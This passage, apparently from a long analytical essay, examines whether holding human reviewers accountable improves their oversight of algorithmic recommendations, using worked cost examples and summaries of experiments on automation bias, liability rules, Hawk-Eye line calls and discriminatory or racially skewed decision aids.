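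Checking may still be worthwhile for the public when it is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer. Suppose each missed error costs a claimant 5,000. With the better tool, a check prevents an average harm of 0.005 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 15, which is more than its cost of 10. But the agency traces only one missed error in ten, so even if the reviewer's penalty were the full 5,000, she would save an average of only 1.50 by checking.

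*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Some workers rationally stop checking even without automation bias, and small differences in their ability to detect errors produce abrupt differences in behaviour. The same happens in the simple example. With a penalty of 3,500 and the 5% tool, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves 10.50 by checking, so she checks. A colleague who would catch 55% would save only 9.63, so he doesn't check and catches nothing. Training him slightly better could therefore greatly increase the number of errors he catches, although the paper also finds that better checking ability can lead some workers to delegate too much.

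An agency can restore the incentive without enormous penalties. Yin and colleagues propose planting files in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for catching the error. Airport software similarly shows screeners fictional weapons. If 2% of a reviewer's files contain a planted error, the agency always knows when she misses one. The reward for catching it then needs to exceed 10 / (0.02 × 0.6), about 833, however accurate the tool is. Ordinary spot checks raise q but don't have this effect, because the tool is right in nearly all the files the agency picks. The planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

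An agency could also choose a tool with predictable weaknesses, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. If all the errors of the 0.5% tool fell in one recognisable tenth of the files, the error rate in that tenth would be 5%, and the penalty of 3,333 would again be enough for those files.

The experimental evidence that people respond to such incentives is mixed. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI tool spent less time on each résumé and followed the tool blindly. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance. People working without AI assistance did do better with the bonus on questions the model got wrong (67.1% correct, against 61.4% without it). The incentives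 in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased cognitive load, and people completed fewer tasks.

### The judge who avoids the wrong mistakes

A judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial can make two kinds of mistake, and she may pay very different prices for them. Let C_release be the cost to her of releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to return to court, and C_detain the cost to her of detaining someone who would have done neither. If the defendant's risk is r, releasing him costs her r × C_release on average, and detaining him costs her (1 − r) × C_detain. She does better by detaining him if

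r > C_detain / (C_detain + C_release).

Suppose that, for the judge, C_detain is 0.5 and C_release is 10. This difference is plausible because newspapers can name a judge who released a man who then killed someone, but nobody can show that a detained man would not have committed a crime. The judge then detains everyone whose risk exceeds 4.8%. But detention can cost an innocent man his job and his home, so suppose that, for society, C_detain is 5 and C_release is 10. The threshold should then be 33%.

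The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 invented defendants. Of these, 200 have a 2% risk, 400 have a 10% risk, 300 have a 20% risk and 100 have a 50% risk.

| Threshold | Detained | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | Cost to the judge | Cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8%, from the judge's own costs | 800 | 650 | 4 | 365 | 3,290 |
| 33%, from the costs to society | 100 | 50 | 104 | 1,065 | 1,290 |

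By following her own incentives, the judge reduces the mistakes that attract blame from 104 to 4, but her total mistakes rise from 154 to 654. Rahwan's argument therefore holds only for the mistakes that she has to answer for. Making her more accountable for both kinds of mistake would not help, because doubling both penalties leaves the threshold unchanged. Somebody would have to increase the consequences she faces for wrongful detention, for instance by publishing how many low-risk defendants each judge detains.

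A reviewer and her agency may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another with different aims. Its example is an employment service that uses an algorithm to decide who gets training. The agency may want to help particular groups improve their qualifications, while a reviewer who doesn't know this picks the people most likely to find work. The paper shows that even if the agency limits how many recommendations reviewers may change, it can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores what they will do. Penalizing reviewers for errors won't fix this unless the agency first tells them what it counts as an error.

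### Blame without control

This argument depends on the accountable person controlling the outcome, but in automated systems she often doesn't. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, she can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

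Air France Flight 447 is one of her cases. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation, although Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them.

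No penalty could have given those pilots a stronger incentive. Elish thinks they had enough information to react, but the system left them badly placed to act on it. Many alarms were sounding, neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Other operators have too little time, such as the Patriot missile operators in the Iraq war described by Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

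Rahwan's argument does seem to work once operators have better displays and more time, but blaming operators makes those improvements less likely. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver may well have been at fault too, since there were concerns that she had been watching her phone. But the more blame she takes, the less falls on the developers in the slower loop, which weakens their incentive to make the system safer.

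Human operators do not always become moral crumple zones. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the first overdose became public nearly two years after it happened, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. If she is right, a judge who releases a defendant who then commits murder is more likely to become one than a benefits reviewer, whose mistakes come to light slowly and in large numbers.

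Often it isn't clear whom to blame. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of "many hands" and listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. If five people handle a file and the agency is equally likely to blame any of them, q in the reviewer's example falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The penalty for missing one of the 5% tool's errors must then exceed 16,667. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible, because people make less effort in groups. This conflicts with having two people verify each result, as the AI Act will require for biometric matches. A second person may catch errors the first one missed, but each may also rely on the other to catch them.

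The law also often protects the official. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, and in many countries a claimant sues the state rather than the official. For these officials, L consists mostly of lost reputation, missed promotion and discipline. Without this protection, a judge could be sued over any release and would have even more reason to detain. An agency that pays the damages also has a reason to give its reviewers enough time, which they can't arrange for themselves.

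Finally, an official can defend herself by saying that she followed the algorithm. Cummings calls the resulting psychological distance a "moral buffer" and warns that users may disclaim responsibility because they feel the machine is in charge. In the fraud agency, this defence removes much of the reason to check. For the judge, it might do some good. If a recommendation to release protects her from some of the blame, reducing her penalty for a wrongful release from 10 to 2, her threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%, much closer to society's 33%. But if the tool recommends detention, her penalty for a wrongful release might rise to 20, which would lower her threshold to 2.4%. In both cases the recommendation changes her decision even if she learns nothing from it.

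### Sharing liability with the developer

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, ask who should pay when a person acts on an algorithm's wrong prediction and harms a third party. In their model, a manufacturer chooses the quality and price of the algorithm. The user sees its prediction and can then make a costly "judgment effort" to learn more about what she would gain from a risky decision. She makes this effort if it costs less than

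(1 − a) × (1 − v) × (s × h − v × w),

where a is how accurate she believes the algorithm to be, v the chance that the risky decision brings her a gain of w, h the harm to the third party, and s the share of that harm for which she is liable. If she has no liability, s is zero and the whole expression is negative, so she never makes the effort. The expression also shrinks as a rises, so the user's vigilance falls as the tool improves, and it falls just as much if she merely believes that the tool has improved.

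Making the user fully liable works well if she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. She pays less for a tool that is likely to make her liable, so the manufacturer has a reason to make a good one. If she overrates the tool, she pays too much for it, and the manufacturer can underinvest in quality. Making the manufacturer fully liable solves this problem but stops the user from checking. When her checking is worthwhile, the best division of liability gives the manufacturer as large a share as possible while leaving her just enough to keep her checking, though even this falls short of the ideal.

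A negligence rule usually does better. Under this rule, the manufacturer pays for all the harm if the algorithm falls below a quality standard, and otherwise the user pays for it all. Obidzinski and Oytana see three practical difficulties: regulators may not know where to set the standard, manufacturers may not know how courts will interpret it, and courts may struggle to determine how much a manufacturer invested in quality.

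Unlike a benefits reviewer, their user buys the algorithm herself. In the public sector, the manufacturer would bear the cost of mistakes through a lower price only if the agency that buys the tool were liable for them. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, an attempt to make developers directly liable, which leaves claimants with product liability and national law.

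### When other people correct the work

A reviewer's decision is often not final. A supervisor or an appeal panel may change it, which makes it harder to tell from the final result whether the reviewer was careful. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026), a preliminary draft, models this with an analyst who writes a first report and a chain of people who then revise it. Let S be the chance that a correct first report is still correct at the end, and R the chance that the revisers repair a mistaken one. If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by Δ, it raises the chance that the final decision is correct by Δ × (S − R), and the chance that the final decision matches the first report by Δ × (S + R − 1).

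Suppose that careful work raises a caseworker's accuracy from 70% to 90% at a cost to her of 10, and that later review preserves 95% of correct decisions and repairs 80% of mistaken ones. Her effort raises the chance of a correct final decision by 3 percentage points, so a bonus for correct outcomes must be at least about 333 to make the effort worthwhile. Her effort raises the chance that the final decision agrees with hers by 15 points, so a bonus of about 67 for agreement is enough. If later review repaired only 10% of mistakes, the required bonuses would be about 59 for correct outcomes and 1,000 for agreement. In general, agreement is the better basis for a reward when review repairs at least half of mistaken decisions.

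If the others approve everything without checking, the first and last decisions always agree, however little effort she makes. A benefit agency would have another problem, because appeal panels see only the cases that people appeal. A caseworker who wrongly stops payments to people who don't know how to appeal would have an excellent record of agreement with the panels.

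## Experiments on reviewers who are held accountable

Rahwan claims that people work more carefully when they bear the consequences. Experimenters can test this by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, telling some of them that they will have to answer for their work, and counting the errors. Other researchers have varied people's pay, and a group of economists has studied officials doing their real jobs.

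### Students and pilots

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier at NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a task that her group gave to students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. In an experiment that did not vary accountability, the aid gave each student six wrong directions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, so they made many errors that accountability might prevent.

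Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that holding students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A benefit agency would be using neither form of accountability if it judged its reviewers by how many files they close each day.

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers varied how accountable the pilots were, but this had no significant effect on their performance. However, a later analysis of the same data found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

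An earlier summary seems to contradict this. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots, and reports that accountable participants in both checked the automation more and made significantly fewer errors. But "accountable" here refers to participants who *perceived themselves* as accountable, whatever the researchers had told them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) makes the same comparison, although its title suggests that accountability itself caused the improvement. The results are compatible because the pilots who felt accountable did better, even though the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

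An agency can impose accountability on its staff, but it can't choose how they feel about it. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and check her instruments without the feeling causing the checking. The pilots' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

It is not clear why the treatment seemed to work on students but not on pilots. Perhaps pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so answering to a researcher as well adds little. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the first explanation is right, officials who already answer to a supervisor and an appeal panel may respond more like the pilots than the students.

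### Telling people that they are responsible

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 undergraduates to identify targets in simulated combat with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and some students were held accountable for their performance. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

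This is what we would expect from the argument about incentives, because checking helps most when the aid is often wrong. But if the students were divided evenly among the four combinations of aid and accountability, each group had only 13 people, so a few unusually careful students could have accounted for much of the difference. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also constantly reminds its user to check, and few agencies would knowingly buy such an inaccurate tool.

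Merely reminding participants of their responsibility did not help in a hiring experiment. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an AI system's analysis. One group received only general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how intensively each participant checked the system's output.

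Participants who learned about possible errors checked more and rated their own decisions more highly. Those who learned that they were responsible did not check more, which surprised Kupfer and colleagues. Participants who checked more intensively also made better choices of applicants, but this is a correlation, and more capable participants may have done both.

The previous section's model of effort suggests a reason for the difference. A warning about errors raises the reviewer's estimate of how often the recommendation is wrong, so checking seems more worthwhile. A notice of responsibility gives her no information about how likely a mistake is to be traced to her, or what would happen to her if it were. The line "85% of flagged claims are honest" at the top of the screen may therefore help the woman with two jobs more than "you are responsible for this decision".

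### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* tested financial incentives instead of words. The researchers recruited 180 people online and paid them to identify blurred images of things such as animals or vehicles, choosing from 16 categories. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or take longer to solve the image themselves.

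The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum payout of £1.80. The first scheme paid for correct answers, no matter how the participant reached them. The second paid half as much for a correct answer, plus a flat bonus if the participant had solved the image herself. The third paid a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

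| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself and being right | None | 3p | 6p, only where AI confidence was low |
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

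Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted bonus made people more accurate. It raised accuracy by just one percentage point overall, but by about 7.5 points on images that people tend to classify better than the AI does. On those images, the share of AI answers that participants accepted without solving the task themselves fell from 22.1% to 13.1%, the most direct evidence that the bonus reduced over-reliance.

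People with the flat bonus often chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer. The rate was 45.4%, compared with 17.3% without a bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some of this must have been honest agreement, because a person who solves an image correctly will match an AI that is also right. But several participants wrote that they did it just to collect the bonus. The equivalent in a benefit office would be a reviewer who opens the wage records because the software logs it, then confirms the stop without reading them.

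People with the targeted bonus were the most accurate, but they also worked more slowly and so gave the fewest correct answers in the time available. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An agency with a long queue of claimants might reasonably prefer a different scheme from an agency whose mistakes cause people to lose their homes.

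In theory, the bonus that exactly compensates a person for the effort of solving a case herself equals the value she puts on that effort divided by her chance of being right. If she values the effort at 2p and has a 50% chance of being right, the bonus should be 4p. *When Thinking Pays Off* acknowledges that both quantities are hard to observe and vary from person to person. To target the bonus, an agency would also need a tool with reliable confidence scores.

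Experiments like this one can't show how a threat to someone's career affects the way they review decisions. The participants earned an average of 81p in performance pay and had no reason to care what the researchers thought of them a month later. An official can lose a promotion, and over several years she learns which mistakes her manager notices. She may work more carefully than someone who stands to lose a few pence, or she may concentrate on protecting herself.

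A five-minute image task also provides little evidence of how a person works after months of similar files, and it can't show how people respond to rare errors. The researchers chose 10 of the 30 images because people tend to do better than the AI on them. If a tool were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, a participant who saw 30 cases would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one error, so most participants would never face the situation that the bonus was supposed to prepare them for.

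### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis provides evidence from people with careers to protect. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge officials' calls on whether a ball had landed in or out. The Hawk-Eye camera system reconstructs where the ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, and a stadium screen displays the result. If the official was wrong, the players and the crowd see the call overturned, usually within a minute or so.

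Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compare 109 men's matches played before tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye challenges with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before then, so the researchers could measure officials' errors in both periods, including errors that nobody challenged. This is a natural experiment because the researchers did not decide which matches had the challenge system. Unlike the invented benefits reviewer, the officials decide first and the machine corrects them, so their position is closer to that of a caseworker whose decisions can be appealed.

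The table shows the errors for every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Without challenges | With challenges, first call | With challenges, after corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball out, official calls it in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Ball in, official calls it out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| All errors | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

There is no sign that officials became careless once a machine could correct them. After adjusting for differences between the matches and shots, Almog and colleagues estimate that the officials' own error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. For shots other than serves, it fell by 2.3 points, or 17%, although this estimate is also uncertain. The error rate for serves, which averaged 150 km/h compared with 83 km/h for other shots, did not change. Extra attention would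 plausibly help most with slower balls, because trying harder only helps if an official has time to see more.

The clearest change was in the kind of mistake the officials made. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

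The rules of tennis may explain why officials prefer to call doubtful balls "in". If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye overrules her, the point is settled. If she wrongly calls it "out", she has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. This makes the correction of a wrong "out" call more embarrassing. After a public reversal, officials also shifted their later close calls in the same match away from the mistake they had just made, and they shifted further when that mistake was a wrong "out" call.

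These findings partly support Rahwan's argument, since the officials did respond to the prospect of being corrected in public, and their overall accuracy did not fall. But much like the judge in the previous section, they avoided the mistakes that attract blame and made more of the other kind. On the hardest serves, those within 20 mm of a line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

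Whether the officials' first calls became better or worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The table shows 2.01 fewer mistaken "out" calls and 0.58 more mistaken "in" calls per 100. If a mistaken "in" call did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the first calls would be worse overall, despite containing fewer mistakes. The two kinds of mistake probably matter about equally in tennis, but they may not in a benefit office or a court.

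Hawk-Eye's corrections account for about 70% of the reduction of 4.9 errors per 100 close balls in the final decisions, and changes in the officials' own calls account for the rest. Similarly, an appeal panel may help claimants more by correcting mistakes than by making the first decision-makers more careful for fear of an appeal.

The shift between the two kinds of mistake is less certain than the headline figures suggest. When Almog and colleagues look only at tournaments they observed both before and after the change, the shift is about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also cannot separate the effect of embarrassment from that of learning, because Hawk-Eye showed officials which of their calls were wrong. Tournament organisers did not use Hawk-Eye's figures to assess umpires for the first couple of years, so the officials were probably responding to something other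 than a formal penalty. Benefit agencies also have no way to check whether a claim is fraudulent as quickly and precisely as Hawk-Eye checks a line call, which it does within seconds and to the nearest few millimetres.

### Answering for the result or for the method

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where an official answers for how a decision turned out, from process accountability, where she answers for how she reached it. A reviewer who telephones an employer, receives a convincing false reply and releases money to a fraudster has done her job under process accountability but made a mistake under outcome accountability. In the invented agency, a colleague who confirms every stop without opening a file will be right about 15% of the time, and he would get credit for those cases under outcome accountability.

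Research on judgment mostly favours process accountability. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. In the dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga uses experiments comparing the two forms to ask whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the decision environment and on other factors that researchers don't yet understand well.

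The experiments with automation don't settle whether outcome or process accountability works better. The students who did better in the 2000 study were accountable for their performance or accuracy, which is closer to outcome accountability. The pilots and students who did better in the 1996 summary felt accountable for their "strategies of interaction with the automation", which is closer to process accountability, but the experimenters had not assigned them that feeling.

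Process accountability still looks like the better choice for a benefits reviewer, mainly because of what happened in tennis. An agency usually learns about only some bad outcomes, and a reviewer who answers for those has a reason to avoid them even if that causes more of the others. If she has to explain every decision in the same way, whether she stops a payment or releases it, she can't protect herself by favoring one or the other.

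However, a crude measure of process can do harm. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people classify images and then let them switch to an AI's answer. Everyone had a short video call with him at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew that he would also review how often they had switched and compare this with the average. They switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

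Nothing in the instructions suggested that using the AI was bad, and the review could not affect anyone's pay. The participants seem to have worried about looking lazy. If agencies track how often officials override a system, as the EDPS suggests, this could have a similar effect on officials who know that someone will compare their rates. Some would probably override sound recommendations to look independent, while others might follow bad ones to avoid standing out.

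Who examines the work also matters. In an experiment with 208 people, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, asked participants to describe 20 images in writing and told each one that either a graduate or ChatGPT would grade the descriptions. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer descriptions in less time (251 characters in 85 seconds, versus 229 characters in 94 seconds), but their descriptions were worse for a given length. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. If officials react similarly, an agency that uses a language model to audit its reviewers' written reasons may receive longer explanations with less thought behind them.

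Even an honest reviewer may be unable to explain afterwards how she reached a decision. The pilots who "remembered" instrument readings that had never appeared were presumably not lying. An agency that wants to judge a reviewer's method therefore needs a record made at the time of the decision, showing, for example, which documents she opened, whom she called and what she concluded before she saw the score.

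## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Even a conscientious reviewer can increase an agency's errors, because she can overturn right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, so she corrects 20 errors and misses 30. She also overturns 5% of the 950 right ones, which adds about 48 new errors. The agency ends up with about 78 errors, compared with 50 if she had approved every recommendation.

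At that catch rate, she reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than 20 of the 950 right recommendations, or about 2.1%. More generally, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that she catches, and f the share of right recommendations that she overturns. Review reduces errors if

p × d > (1 − p) × f.

With only two possible decisions, such as paying or not paying, this means more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, 20 of her roughly 68 overrides are right, or about 30%.

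The calculation counts all errors equally, which an agency may not want to do. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each error she introduces, her review reduces total harm even though it increases the number of errors.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding levels of human oversight. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or intervene when it is wrong and trust it when it is right. At best, the third level lets the person and the system together do better than either alone, which researchers call synergy. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an agency applying their standard would count the errors its reviewer introduced as well as the 20 she caught.

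Real participants have done worse than this invented reviewer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with preregistered hypotheses, an AI system gave advice that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. They therefore caught about 39% of the errors but also overturned about 28% of the right answers. Even if every override of wrong advice led to a right answer, errors rose from 25% of trials to about 36%.

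### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first paid 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to represent work. Each also received experimental money worth about €4.30 to represent a loan, which then tripled, and chose how much to send back to the lender.

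The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from 91–92% to about 85%. The researchers had no separate test data and warn that the models may perform worse on new applicants.

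In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each judged 12 pairs of applicants, with HR staff choosing whom to hire and bankers choosing whom to lend to. No AI advice was given to 460 of them, while 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The bias was visible to participants. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a separate grade for every characteristic, so a woman's profile could have two minus signs next to "Female".

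The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

| | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
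| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI thus reversed the professionals' gender bias, although they often ignored its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. This reluctance did not protect the women, because a recommendation that people follow only slightly more often than chance still shifts the results when it always favors the same group.

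The professionals had also stated their own preferences before they began. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so neither AI weakened or strengthened them. This eases the worry that people would use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely. It also means that nationality still influenced decisions after it was removed from the model.

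The payment scheme complicates the result. The generic models seemed to be more accurate because they used gender and nationality, so participants had a financial incentive to follow the biased advice. Many companies might have the same incentive, but a benefits official on a fixed salary does not.

Afterwards, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and small workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employers and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging "soft" qualities and doubted that it could rate an interview. They complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override its recommendations.

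Hiring and lending are not public decisions, and the participants compared two applicants, whereas a benefits reviewer usually judges one claim against a rule. Still, the participants had both a warning and a visible explanation, so the study seriously challenges the idea that these will lead a reviewer to correct a discriminatory system.

### Risk scores and race

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) studied a decision that courts make with the help of algorithms. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested before trial or fail to appear in court, and another 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people whose outcomes the researchers knew, and estimated each person's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

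The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 0 or 1. A predicted risk of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if he doesn't. The table gives average scores for four of the six ways of working they tested.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
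| Risk score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the risk score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score shown, actual outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People predicted better with the algorithm's help in nearly every condition, but never as well as the algorithm. The differences look small, and nobody seems to have added much. About 32% of the defendants in the sample were arrested or missed court, so answering "30%" for every defendant without reading any profiles would have scored about 0.78, as high as the best group of participants.

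To catch errors, people would have to rely less on the algorithm when it is wrong. They relied on it more when it performed better in only one of ten combinations of task and presentation (loan predictions with an explanation). In three of the five pretrial conditions, they relied on it more when it performed worse. They also could not judge their own performance. Their confidence was either unrelated to how well they had done or, in two of the loan conditions, higher among those who had done worse.

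Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the risk people would have predicted on their own, participants who simply saw the score gave it about 50% of the weight in their predictions for black defendants, but only 12% for white defendants. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises an earlier pretrial experiment that found a smaller gap in the same direction. In that experiment, the score's influence in raising predictions was 25.9% stronger for black defendants, but its influence was about the same for both groups when it suggested a lower risk.

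Green and Chen describe an "empty cycle of oversight", in which agencies introduce algorithms to improve human decisions and then ask the same humans to oversee the algorithms. Their participants were members of the public, not judges, and predicted risk without deciding whether to release anyone. A judge might accept that a defendant has a 40% risk of missing court and still release him because his children depend on him.

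### When advice matches a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term selective adherence for following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes about the person concerned. In 2023 they reported three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

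This finding shows only that a machine's advice swayed people no more than an expert's did. They may have relied too much on both.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, which suggests that the algorithm gave people an occasion to act on a prejudice they already had.

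The third experiment recruited civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal. Alternatively, civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than the general public, or the participants may have guessed what the experiment was about.

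A model that treats two groups alike can still lead to unequal results if its reviewers treat them differently. Suppose half of the 850 honest people whom the invented agency wrongly flags belong to an ethnic minority. If the reviewer clears 50% of the majority claimants but only 30% of the minority claimants, about 213 people in the majority and 298 in the minority remain without their money. The agency would have to compare the reviewer's overrides across groups to find this, because testing the model would not show it.

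### Better systems and less useful overrides

In the table, the reviewer from the opening example checks recommendations from systems of different accuracy. In each case, she catches 40% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the right ones.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors with review | Review helps if wrongful overrides stay below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
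| 85%, as with the invented agency's fraud flags | 850 | 518 | Any rate |
| 25% | 250 | 188 | 13.3% |
| 5% | 50 | 78 | 2.1% |
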